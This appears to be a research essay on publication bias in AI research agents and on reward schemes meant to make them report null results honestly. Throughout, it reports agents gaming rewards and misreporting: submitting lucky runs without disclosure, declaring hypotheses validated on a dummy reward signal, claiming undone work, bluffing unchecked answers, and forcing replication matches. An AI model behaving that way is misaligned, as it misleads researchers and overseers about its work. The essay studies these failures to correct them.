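The 22.6% rate shows that these agents were willing to report failures, but the credit rule may not be the reason, because several other things could lower the rate.

One is that human papers have already passed through a filter. Franco and colleagues found that researchers never wrote up 65% of their null studies. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an AI system can write up its negative results automatically and cheaply, so it has less reason to leave them in a file drawer. The agents' rate may therefore be closer to the true success rate of research. If 23% of their hypotheses were true, and each study had 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the share of positive results would be

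0.23 × 0.80 + 0.77 × 0.05 ≈ 0.22,

with no selective reporting at all.

The agents may also have been bad at finding methods that work. Their most popular topic was continual learning, teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Maier reports that 76% of the human papers on this topic proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favours successful methods, but the gap is too large to ignore. In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and did not propose a solution. If they had few successes, they had to report failures or nothing, even if they would have preferred to report successes.

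Another complication is that the first laboratory had a structured system for replicating earlier work. In the SCORE project, about half of the papers replicated, so a large share of replications would lower the success rate, though not to 22.6% by itself. The agents' small models could lower it further if some published methods work only on larger models. Comparing the success rates of replications and original studies within each laboratory would show how much this matters.

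The same laboratory also accounts for all of the agents' overall advantage in quality ratings. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as more rigorous than that of humans. In the comparison that Maier describes, two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers and 202 matched human preprints. The agent papers scored about two points higher out of ten for both rigour and how well their claims matched the evidence. But papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The ratings are also doubtful, because all 21 text-only LLM judges that the researchers tested failed a basic check involving papers with scrambled words.

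Finally, the agents' instructions may have mattered as much as the credit. An agent told that negative results are valuable could report them even if they earned no credit. To isolate the effect of the credit rule, the researchers would need some laboratories to reward only positive results while keeping the topics, models and instructions the same. Even comparing the success rate before and after the rule began would help, as long as the agents kept working on similar questions.

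### Null results stated too strongly

The agents were much better at reporting null results than at interpreting them. Of the 552 abstracts that contained a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that the effect did not exist. Human authors make this mistake too, in 23% of the negative statements that Aczel and colleagues examined. Because the first figure is a share of abstracts and the second is a share of statements, we can't conclude from them that agents do worse than humans, though we also have no reason here to think they do better.

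Equal credit removes the reward for a positive result, but it doesn't discourage this mistake because any reward for a clear result remains. Suppose a study finds that a method raises accuracy by two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 7. The agent should conclude that the study was too small to tell whether the method helps. But "the method does not help" sounds more like a discovery, and if the rule gives the same credit for any negative result, the agent loses nothing by writing that instead.

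Some null results had no bearing on the research question. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and presented them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. A community that welcomes negative results needs a way to separate them from broken experiments, or its literature will fill with errors like this one.

Reviewers in the community sometimes penalized papers for disclosing limitations. The agents had founded their own journal, whose text-only referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. The referees then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly described the limitation. An agent rewarded based on such reviews would gain almost nothing by disclosing a weakness.

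Referees did better when they could run the code. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into programs and tested them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a paper's main conclusion, and so did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The tests show that many conclusions were wrong even though negative results earned equal credit, but they covered only criticised papers, so they don't give an error rate for the whole community.

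### Research City

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes another large deployment, Research City, which uses a different funding rule. Research City has included about ten thousand agents. A few hundred of them act as lead researchers, who submit proposals and compete for computing time. LLM judges score each proposal before the work begins, and the funding does not depend on the result, so a laboratory loses no computing credit if its idea fails.

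Agents there have reported several failures. One laboratory found that widening a model late in training made it unusable, and another found that neither of its remedies for a demographic bias worked. A third reported that its measurement disagreed with the numerical prediction in its proposal. When Asaria and colleagues asked one group to prove better bounds on a quantity in combinatorics, it explained where each technique got stuck and did not invent a proof.

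The most prominent finding is positive, however. One laboratory reported that a language model built from a smaller trained one could reach the same quality with about 30% less computation. Other laboratories tested the claim independently and did not all agree. This is encouraging because it means later studies did not simply confirm a popular result.

Asaria and colleagues give no overall share of positive results, so their study can't be compared with the 22.6%. Their agents are also told that a negative result is a legitimate outcome, and some are assigned to propose replications and try to refute earlier work. The credit rule, the instructions and the assigned roles all work against the incentive to report positive results. That incentive could still return through reputation, which depends on a project's success. If judges can see an agent's reputation and a null result counts as a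 failure, an agent that reports one may find its next proposal harder to fund.

### Two negative papers that passed review

Agents have also had negative results accepted at venues for human or mixed audiences. The AI Scientist, for example, tested a way of training neural networks to combine familiar parts in new ways, found that it did not help, and had its paper accepted at a workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better. The workshop wanted papers about ideas that had failed in practice, so a negative result was an advantage there, and the acceptance is weak evidence of how agents or reviewers behave elsewhere.

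People also decided what to submit. The developers submitted three manuscripts, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that only one scored above the acceptance threshold. They had agreed beforehand to withdraw any accepted paper.

The second paper came from the project by Trehan and Chopra. Their agents set out to detect jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, by measuring semantic entropy, which is how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. The finished paper explained why this approach fails. Agents4Science accepted it along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions.

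The reviewers valued the negative result but wanted more. One AI reviewer praised its "clear empirical negative results" but listed the lack of a positive alternative as a weakness. The human reviewer wrote that the paper would have been more significant if it had explored other methods. These comments may be reasonable, since a working detector would be more useful than a failed one, but an agent trained on them would learn to treat a null result as incomplete without a success.

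In Trehan and Chopra's study, people worked with Claude Code through two rounds of editing, one of them to tone down overoptimistic claims. In the failed projects, the agents often reported success when the experiment had plainly gone wrong. One agent declared its hypothesis validated although the experiment had used only a dummy reward signal. Because agents and people produced the published negative paper together, it doesn't show what the agents would have written alone.

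### Credit rules and the training literature

The models in these studies learned from similar literature, but their reports varied widely. On InnovationEval, where the task was to improve a score, agents reported their best runs. In the community that gave equal credit to negative results, most studies reported that their hypothesis was not supported. Similar literature can't explain this difference by itself. It could come from the credit rule, or from the instructions and kind of task that came with it.

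This explanation fits the two agents assessed by NeurIPS standards less well. They reported failure, even though a striking success would have served them better. The reason may be that credit was harder for them to get. On InnovationEval, an agent could improve its score by repeating a run and keeping the best result. Inventing a detector that works is much harder, and claiming to have done so would have been a more obvious lie. If this is right, agents will inflate results mostly where this is easy to do and hard to recognise as misconduct, as when they switch outcomes in a dataset.

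Training on published papers better explains the badly interpreted null results. Few papers state which effects their data rule out, so models have had little chance to learn how. Training on human approval could have the same effect if people prefer a definite answer to an uncertain one. The credit rule cannot be the whole cause, because the model that Balani and Panda tested also described inconclusive data as a clean null, even though it earned no credit for any result.

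An experiment could separate these causes by giving the same agents questions with known answers and randomly assigning them one of three reward rules. The first would reward only positive results, the second positive and null results equally, and the third only conclusions that matched the evidence, including the conclusion that a study was too small to answer the question. If the agents claimed too many successes only under the first rule, the incentive would explain the bias. If they still claimed too many under the third, the bias would have come from training.

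## Rewards that do not depend on a positive result

Ideally, developers would reward an agent for reaching the conclusion its evidence supports, but for most new studies nobody knows what that conclusion is. Developers have to score something else, such as the study's plan, the agent's forecasts, or its attempts to repeat earlier experiments. In mathematics, a program can check the answer directly. Most of these rewards can still end up favoring positive results, and some can favor negative ones.

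### Judging the plan before the results

A journal reviews a registered report in two stages. Before anyone knows the results, reviewers assess the question and methods, and the journal decides whether to publish the study. After the study, reviewers mainly check that the authors did what they had proposed, so a null result is not a reason to reject the paper.

The psychology figures given earlier come from *An Excess of Positive Results* by Scheel and colleagues (2021), which examined the first hypothesis in 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers and 71 registered reports. Results were positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. With only 71 registered reports, the 95% confidence interval for the 44% figure runs from about 32% to 56%, still far below 96%.

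The review process may not explain the whole gap. Researchers who expect a null result gain the most from a guarantee of publication, and the guarantee may encourage others to test riskier ideas. Scheel and colleagues suggest that reduced publication bias, fewer false positives, or both plausibly explain part of the gap.

A developer could score an agent's plan in the same way. The agent would receive a question and a description of the data, but not the data itself. It would state its hypothesis, main outcome and analysis, along with the results that would count for or against the hypothesis. An LLM judge would score the plan, and the developer would set the reward before giving the agent the data. In the job-support trial, an agent that named employment at twelve months as its main outcome would earn the same reward whether or not the programme raised employment. Searching the other outcomes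 for a significant result would not increase that reward.

The judge could still favour positive results by preferring plans that predict a large effect. To prevent this, the developer could have it score each study twice, once assuming that the effect exists and once assuming that it does not, and use the lower score as the reward. A study would then get a high reward only if it were worth running in both cases.

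A reward for the plan alone does not depend on anything that happens afterwards, including whether the code works and whether the agent reports all its outcomes. It could encourage agents to promise more than they can do. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, 68 of 135 papers already claimed work that the agent had not done. In the immigration study, Claude Code often wrote a rule for reaching its verdict and then ignored it.

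The developer could add a second reward for following the plan, given by a judge that sees the code and report but not the estimates. The judge should penalise undisclosed changes to the plan and accept well-explained ones. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021), which examined how closely preregistered studies had kept to their plans, points out that following a plan is not always feasible or even desirable, but that undisclosed changes can mislead readers who don't check the plan. For example, an agent that discovers that a third of the earnings data are missing should change its analysis.

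### Scoring forecasts

Scoring a plan takes judgement, but scoring a forecast takes only an outcome. Suppose an agent gives a probability q that an effect will hold up in a new study. The Brier score is

(q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the effect holds up and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that 36% of the effects in a field hold up, as in the psychology replications that Chauhan used. An agent that always says 90% has an average score of

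0.36 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.64 × (0.9 − 0)² ≈ 0.52,

while one that always says 36% averages 0.23. In general, if the true rate is p, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The agent can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so the agent does best by stating the probability it believes. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The score also rewards an agent for telling strong hypotheses from weak ones. If half of the effects have a 60% chance of holding up and the other half have a 12% chance, an agent that knows which are which averages 0.17.

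This works only if the outcomes come from a complete record. Journals presented 48 of 51 antidepressant trials as positive, but the FDA judged only 38 of all 74 trials positive. The table shows two forecasters' average Brier scores on the journals' record and on the FDA's.

| Forecast | Outcomes from the journals | Outcomes from the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Always 94% | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Always 51% | 0.24 | 0.25 |

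If a developer took the outcomes from journals, the accurate forecaster would score about four times worse than the biased one. Training on those scores would then teach the agent the publication bias the developer wanted to remove.

Complete records are scarce, and detecting small errors in an agent's predictions takes many outcomes. If the true rate is 36%, the gap in score between an agent that predicts 90% and one that predicts 36% exceeds twice its standard error after about 13 outcomes. For agents that predict 49% and 36%, this takes about 220 outcomes, more than the 164 papers that the SCORE teams tested.

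An agent that chose its own questions could score well by picking trivial ones. If it is right to be 99% sure of something, its average score is 0.01, but nobody learns much, so someone else should choose the questions. Someone else should also run the studies, because an agent could make its own forecasts come true by p-hacking when it had predicted success, or by running a study too small to detect an effect when it had predicted failure.

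Even a perfectly calibrated agent might write biased reports. A forecasting reward can correct a mistaken expectation that studies usually succeed, but it does not penalize a habit of leading with significant results. Vivalt found that recent models already forecast economics experiments fairly well, so for them this reward may correct only a small error.

### Repeating published experiments

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent for carrying out experiments. They built a set of 310 tasks, called Replica, from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed. It has one hour on a seventh of a powerful graphics chip to run the experiment, at a smaller scale if necessary, and produce the missing figure and a write-up.

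Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without access to the missing figure. GPT-5.5 then judges the agent's work. It has the original figure, inspects the agent's code and logs, and can rerun the code. It scores five things from 0 to 1: how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well the new figure supports the paper's claim, how faithfully the agent implemented the method, how well the agent used its time and computing power, and whether the agent acted with integrity. The reward is the average of the five scores.

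Falck and colleagues used 242 of the tasks to train Faraday, an agent that is built on a fairly small model and delegates its coding to OpenAI's Codex. On the other 68 tasks, from scientific fields it had not trained on, Faraday outscored Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 60% of the time. On the training tasks, its advantage came mainly from more thorough experiments and closer matches to the paper's claim and figure. Its integrity scores were about the same as Claude's.

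Some of Faraday's best runs show more careful science. In one task, the agent had to train a neural network to produce a regular rhythm. Codex, working alone, pushed the network towards the desired behaviour with special starting values and extra training objectives, then selected a favourable version. When Faraday's coding tool tried to build the network by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. But Falck and colleagues chose such examples from the tasks where Faraday had the largest lead, so the examples don't show how Faraday usually behaves.

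The judge is also an imperfect measure of good science. On ten tasks where it disagreed with a simpler judge, its rankings correlated at 0.19 with those of human experts. The experts' rankings correlated at only 0.30 with one another, so there may have been little agreement for a judge to match.

The reward depends on more than whether a figure matches the paper. In one sample rubric, an agent whose results contradict the paper can get full marks for the claim if it ran the right comparison and explains that the smaller scale changed the outcome. It gets the lowest score if it doesn't mention the contradiction. Falck and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 improve Codex's instructions over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback. The resulting instructions include the line "an honest miss scores far better than a manufactured match". This is one model's reading of the feedback, but it suggests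 that the judge often caught agents forcing a match.

Under the rubrics, the published claim still counts as correct, and the agent has to explain any mismatch. If the claim is false, an agent that tests it honestly can lose points for both the figure and the claim. Falck and colleagues write that they have largely avoided this problem by choosing well-regarded, highly cited papers. They add that a larger set would need judges that recognise when a result does not replicate, and agents that test for this and report it honestly. Choosing highly cited papers may not do much to prevent the problem, since in psychology and economics the papers that failed to replicate had more citations on average than those that replicated.

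Another of their experiments comes close to testing whether Faraday agrees with whatever it reads. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite ten papers to make a different claim in the same setting, usually the opposite of the original. One rewritten paper claimed that a step in a popular training algorithm was unnecessary, when the original had found it important. Faraday outscored Codex on 19 of 20 altered tasks, ten with rewritten claims and ten with new data. It may have earned its points by supporting the reversed claims, in which case it was probably reproducing false findings, or by reporting that those claims had failed, as a good replicator should. The average scores don't show which happened, but counting how many write-ups supported the reversed claims could.

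Training tasks should therefore include claims known to be false, and the reward should depend on reaching the right verdict. If too few of the claims are false, an agent can earn more reward by always declaring success than by reporting its results honestly. Suppose a tenth of the claims are false, and an honest agent's experiments give the right verdict 80% of the time. An agent that always declares success will be right 90% of the time. If half of the claims are false, it will be right only 50% of the time. Famous failed replications would make poor tasks because a model may remember them, but rewritten claims avoid this problem.

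### Proof checking

Mathematics offers a reward that doesn't depend on the original paper or on a judge's opinion. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a formal language, and a program will check every step. The program accepts any valid proof, whether it shows that a conjecture is true or false. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes how to train a model on these checks. The model gets a reward for a complete proof and smaller rewards for individual steps, depending on where Lean finds the first error.

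AI systems now produce both proofs and disproofs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 21% of those results were counterexamples.

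The counterexamples show that the model doesn't only confirm conjectures. But they can't rule out a bias towards confirmation, because nobody knows what share of open conjectures is false. It is also unclear how much training with proof checkers contributed to this result.

A counterexample is a definite finding, unlike a null result. The closest equivalent to an inconclusive study is an attempt that produces neither a proof nor a disproof. A proof checker does not reward such an attempt. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and had more than 3,600 of these failures. Leaving them unpublished does little harm, because a valid proof stays valid however many other attempts failed. If an agent instead tested 4,000 false hypotheses at the 5% level and published only the significant results, it would publish about 200 false findings.

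Lean checks only the formal statement it receives. An agent that translates a problem into Lean itself could state an easier problem and prove that instead. Full Lean proofs accompanied 42% of OpenAI's results, but four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In training, a developer can prevent this substitution by having someone other than the agent write the statement first. Formal proofs can also be very long. In one example from Epoch AI, the Lean version of an 18-page paper took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the paper relied on a deep result missing from Lean's library.

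Most empirical science has no equivalent of Lean, because its conclusions don't follow from the data by fixed rules. A program can confirm that the code for the job-support trial produces the reported estimate, but not that the participants answered truthfully or that those who dropped out resembled those who stayed. Data also can't prove that an effect is exactly zero.

Simulated data come closer because the true effect is known. Gunsilius and colleagues created the effect in their trials, and a developer could use similar trials to reward correct conclusions, whether positive or null. However, the agent might learn patterns specific to the simulation. If most simulated programmes had no effect, it could earn a high reward by reporting a null every time.

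### Answers that a program cannot check

Sometimes a computer can check one answer but not its opposite. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether short programs were correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the program failed, which a computer could check. But tests can't prove that a program is correct, so a model that answered "correct" received the reward without any check.

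Suppose "correct" always earns b, a valid counterexample earns r, and the model's counterexamples work a share p of the time. On a buggy program, a model earns b by bluffing and an average of pr by looking for the bug. Looking pays better only if

pr/b > 1.

For one of the models, p was 0.735, so a counterexample had to pay at least 1.36 times as much as the unchecked answer.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, with ratios above and below this threshold. No run above the threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing, although bluffing increased at first in some of them. Runs well below the threshold usually ended with the model mostly bluffing.

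A higher payment for finding faults was not always better. The table shows how often two models correctly recognised a program without bugs.

| Model | Before training | After training, pr/b = 2 | After training, pr/b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5 | 74% | 78% | 52% |

At the highest ratio, the models flagged 93% and 87% of the buggy programs as buggy, but they also flagged roughly half of the correct ones. An agent that is rewarded too heavily for refuting published findings could similarly learn to reject true ones. Prompting alone can have this effect. In Balani and Panda's test, the model doubted a real effect in nearly every response when asked for brutal criticism.

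The researchers also replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded the honest answer at random. The average reward was the same at the start, but better evidence no longer raised it. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the models trained with the checker stayed honest or recovered, while all nine trained with the lottery ended up bluffing. An LLM judge that can't tell good evidence from bad may therefore do more harm than its average scores suggest.

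In the logic puzzles, a program could check both answers. A model could prove that a statement followed from the given facts, or list everything that did follow and show that the statement was not among them. When models received a reward only for valid evidence of either kind, they stayed 90% to 99.5% honest.

### Rewards for null results and for doubt

In empirical research, the nearest thing to checkable evidence for a null result is a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any effect that matters. Suppose a study's plan sets 0.2 as the smallest standardised effect that matters. With 50 people in each group, even an estimate of zero has an interval from −0.39 to 0.39, so the study can't rule out an important effect. Even with an estimate of zero, the study would need about 193 people in each group to rule out an effect of 0.2.

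If any null result earned a reward, an agent would have no reason to recruit the extra people. When the true effect is 0.2, the study with 50 people per group misses it about 83% of the time, so agents could easily collect rewards by running small studies. Rewarding only informative null results removes that incentive. It also discourages agents from presenting an inconclusive result as proof of no effect, as many did in the community of 936 agents.

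An agent can get a narrow interval without doing the study properly. If a bug scrambles the labels for the treated and untreated groups, a large dataset will give a very precise estimate near zero whatever the treatment does, and the agent would be rewarded for a faulty analysis.

Rewarding an agent for admitting uncertainty has a similar problem. A common rule pays 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p gains from answering only if

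λ < p / (1 − p).

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on a small model that solved about 70% of school mathematics problems correctly, which gives a threshold of about 2.3. The payoffs they report correspond to penalties of about 3 and 9. The model kept answering under the smaller penalty, but under the larger one it learned to say "I don't know" to at least 97% of the problems, including many it could have solved.

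A research agent could learn to end every report with a call for more research if its judge penalized overclaiming severely but never penalized excessive caution. Its reports would avoid false findings but would be useless. A proper scoring rule reduces this risk because an agent that assigns every effect a 50% chance of being real scores worse than one that estimates those chances accurately.

### Rewarding disclosure separately

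A model that has learned to bluff may still have the information needed for an honest answer. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity from before reinforcement learning to tell true statements from false ones in the logic puzzles. When they applied it to ten models that had learned to bluff, it still ranked a true statement above a false one 92% to 99% of the time.

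OpenAI has tried to get models to disclose such information themselves. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to write a "confession" after each answer and rewarded the confession for honesty, regardless of the answer's score. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the confessions rarely missed misbehaviour. OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare the method to an "anonymous tip line". A model that cheated keeps its reward for the task and earns another for admitting it, so it has no incentive to lie in the confession.

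A separate reward for disclosure might have helped with the agents on InnovationEval, which knowingly submitted their luckiest runs and barely disclosed it. They could have kept their high scores and also been rewarded for stating plainly that the improvement was mostly luck.

But agents would still have every reason to pick the best run. A confession helps only if someone reads it, and a user who wants a publishable result can delete it. Even a prominent disclosure may not be enough. In the job-support trial, agents reported running large numbers of tests and still presented a false positive as their main finding. A useful confession would have to say that the finding could easily be due to chance.

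The reward also depends on the judge knowing what the agent did. If the judge rewards every admission, the agent will learn to confess to things it never did, and readers will stop taking the confessions seriously. Checking confessions against the logs lets the judge penalise false admissions, but it will miss choices the logs don't record, such as picking a subgroup after looking at a chart. An agent also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. When Claude Fable 5 wrongly concluded that it had finished all its planned experiments, an honest confession would have contained the same error.

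*Split Personality Training* teaches a model to report honestly by training a small set of additional weights. These are switched off while the model carries out its task, so training them can't change how it does the task. Confession training changes the model's ordinary weights, so it could in theory make the model worse at its task.

The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. Developers can check factual answers much more easily than research shortcuts, so they could train agents to admit factual mistakes and hope that the agents also admit to shortcuts. They could test this on the InnovationEval projects by comparing each agent's confession with its transcript.

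## Supplying missing null results and checking analyses

An agent can't learn about an unpublished trial from its reward, even if the reward is perfectly fair, so developers have to add missing results to its training data or to the literature it searches. Trial registries already hold some outcomes that no journal printed, and replication projects such as SCORE publish failed replications. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* recommends electronic laboratory notebooks for collecting failed reactions.

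An agent can also leave out null results of its own by running many analyses and reporting only one. More data won't prevent this, but researchers have developed ways to check for it.

### Learning from failed reactions

Most of the experiments with failure data come from chemistry. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an early success by Raccuglia and colleagues (2016), who trained a machine learning model on one laboratory's unpublished failed reactions. The model chose better conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds than experienced chemists did. According to *A Survey of Datasets, Preprocessing, Modeling Mechanisms, and Simulation Tools*, the team also turned the model into a tree of if-then rules, which suggested new hypotheses about what makes the reactions work. But the team compared the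 model with chemists, not with the same model trained without the failures, so the result doesn't show how much the failures contributed.

Chemists rarely report failed syntheses. In *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks*, Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues (2019) wanted to learn from failed attempts to make a porous material called HKUST-1, so they had to reconstruct a typical series of failures themselves.

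Bisht and colleagues also describe how Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2022) tested publication bias more directly. Models trained on tens of thousands of published reactions averaged errors of 15% or more, compared with about 5% for models trained on systematically varied experiments. When the researchers gave a training set the same excess of successes as the published literature, the correlation between predictions and results fell from 0.78 to 0.49. A few thousand varied examples, including failures, improved the predictions substantially.

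Training on failures seems to help most when successes are scarce. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a language model trained on 396,145 patented reactions, which correctly predicted 52.9% of the reactions in a new family. Further training on 22 successful reactions raised this to 54.9%, while reinforcement learning on the same 22 successes and 748 artificial failures raised it to 58.6%. With 220 successes, training on the successes alone worked better. The two methods differ in more than their data, so the failures may not explain the whole gain.

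*FREA* (2026) has a cleaner comparison of training with and without failed reactions. It measures how often a model ranks a feasible reaction above an infeasible one (AUROC), where guessing gives 50%. The model initially scored 72.8%. It scored 71.4% after another round of training on successful reactions alone, and 75.2% when the same round also included computer-generated failures. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

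### Proposals for research agents

Predicting reactions is a much narrower task than planning and writing up a study. No published experiment seems to have tested whether giving a research agent null results makes its conclusions more accurate, though there are several proposals.

Chauhan wants a database that agents can search, in which each null result has its hypothesis, protocol, effect size, confidence interval and a link to any preregistration. This would reduce the null result gap at its source. Chauhan also proposes that benchmarks score agents on their use of retracted papers:

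1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim).

A report with 40 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, would score 0.975. This score would detect a real weakness, since in one study that Chauhan cites, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality assessments of 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers and never mentioned the retractions or other concerns. But a failed replication does not usually lead to a retraction, so an agent could rely entirely on false positives and still score 1.

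Chauhan's last proposal is a "training corpus card", on which researchers who write a paper with AI would disclose what the system had learned from. One entry would be the share of claims in the corpus that are null or negative, which is 8% in Chauhan's example. To interpret that number, a reader would need to know how many claims should be null. Briggs and colleagues estimate that about 80% of tests in political science should give null results, so 8% would be far too low there. It might be accurate in a field that uses large samples to test ideas that are likely to be true.

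Bisht and colleagues propose a public registry where agents would have to record each hypothesis before testing it. Agents could do this automatically, and the failed hypotheses would become training data for later models. But an agent could still test its hypotheses first and register only the ones that worked, unless the program that runs its experiments blocks unregistered ones.

Agents may also ignore null results even when they have access to them. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26% of cases.

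### Why unlabelled failures teach little

A failed experiment can mean that the hypothesis is false or that someone made a mistake. This ambiguity matters less for a model that predicts reactions, because the record still shows that a recipe did not work in that laboratory. It matters more for a research agent, which usually has to determine whether the hypothesis is true.

Suppose that half of the hypotheses in a database are true. A sound experiment detects a true effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time, while a botched experiment always gives a null result. After a null result from a sound experiment, the chance that the hypothesis is true falls from 50% to 17%. If half of the experiments were botched and nobody recorded which ones, it falls only to 38%. If nine in ten were botched, it falls to 48%, so an agent learns almost nothing from the null result.

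Lee therefore suggests labelling each failure by its cause. Lee also proposes an experiment to test whether the labels help, but nobody has run it. Models would forecast the results of clinical trials with no extra information, with related successes, with related failures, with both, or with both plus the labels. Lee predicts that successes alone will make the forecasts worse and that labelled failures will help most.

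Lee's main measure, AUROC, would not show whether the failures had made the model less optimistic, which is the most important effect. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the trials, so it would be the same if the model overestimated every trial's chance of success by ten percentage points. The Brier score would show a change in optimism.

The labels could also be biased. Reviewers in the experiment by Emerson and colleagues found twice as many errors in a paper when its result was null, so people who know the result may be too quick to label a null study as badly run. A fairer method is to include a treatment already known to work. If the experiment misses that effect too, the procedure probably failed.

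### Replaying the agent

More null results in the literature would not have prevented the false positives in the job-support trial, where the agents chose among many analyses of one dataset. To correct for this kind of choice, Gunsilius and colleagues use the fact that an agent is a program. A human researcher can't forget the data, but anyone can restart an agent with the same prompt and different data. Their method has five steps:

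1. The agent analyses the full dataset, reports a p-value, and saves the code for its chosen analysis.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data, for example 200 of the 2,000 participants.
3. The researcher runs the saved code on each subsample and sorts the subsamples into two groups: those with a p-value at least as small as the reported one, and the rest.
4. A fresh copy of the agent analyses subsamples from both groups, without being told about the original analysis. Afterwards, it compares its choice with the original.
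5. The researcher calculates how often the agent chose the original analysis in each group and uses the two rates to correct the p-value.

If p is the reported p-value, a the rate in the favourable group and b the rate in the other, the corrected value is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The adjusted p-value is a fraction, calculated as if there were no effect. The denominator is the share of all datasets on which the agent would report this analysis, and the numerator is the share on which it would report the analysis with a p-value at least as small as the one observed. If the agent is equally likely to report the analysis whether or not the p-value is that small, the adjustment leaves the p-value unchanged.

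Gunsilius and colleagues applied this to the minimum wage data, from a 1994 study of fast-food restaurants. GPT-6-Luna reported that a higher minimum wage had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant, with p = 0.025. In about 3,000 replays, it chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. The corrected p-value is

0.0252 × 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) ≈ 0.043.

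The replays leave some uncertainty about the two rates. To allow for this, Gunsilius and colleagues call a result significant only if the upper confidence limit of the corrected p-value is below 0.05. Here the limit was 0.052, so the result was no longer significant.

They tested the method on the job-support trial and on data from three published studies, replacing the treatment with a fake one that could have no effect. The table shows how often GPT-6-Luna's results were significant.

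| Data | Datasets | Agent's own p-value | After correction | Test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-support trial, no effect | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% | about 5% |
| Published studies, fake treatment | 102 | 97.1% | 5.9% | about 5% |
| Job-support trial, employment up 6.2 points | 99 | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Job-support trial, employment up 9.6 points | 99 | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removed nearly all of the false positives, leaving a rate of 5.1%, though with 99 datasets the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. The correction also missed about half of the smaller real effects, partly because the agent sometimes chose an outcome the programme had not affected. In 19 of the 99 datasets with no effect, no replay chose the original analysis, so the method gave no estimate and the result counted as not significant.

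### Agents' own corrections

Agents often try to correct for their own searching by counting the tests they ran and raising the p-value to match. On the minimum wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replay method gave 0.053. Its count on subsamples of the same data ranged from 6 to 194. A valid correction would have to cover every analysis the agent might have reported on different data, not just the ones it ran. Across the replays, the agent reported 129 distinct analyses, so its count of 26 was too small for a valid correction, even though correcting for 26 tests already left no real evidence for the finding.

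Replays can also reveal choices that an agent doesn't recognise as selective. In another test, a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna for the "most compelling finding" on immigration and support for welfare. The agent tried six outcomes, described this in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", and led with the one that had the clearest effect. In replays, the agent was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result was favourable as it was overall.

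That finding was also unwelcome to the think tank, because it linked immigration to lower support for government help for the unemployed. The agent led with it in 13 of 20 runs, and in 11 of 20 when the request came from an anti-immigration group. This suggests that the agent was looking for a clear result, as it had been asked to, rather than trying to please the user politically.

### What replays miss

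The method detects choices that depend on the data, so it won't catch an agent that always makes the same bad choice. If an agent always leaves out an important control variable, it will choose the same analysis in both groups and its p-value will stay the same. The method also relies on the agent to describe its analysis accurately and to behave much the same on small samples as on large ones. The agent may miss a modest effect in 200 participants that it would notice in 2,000, so the correction could be too small.

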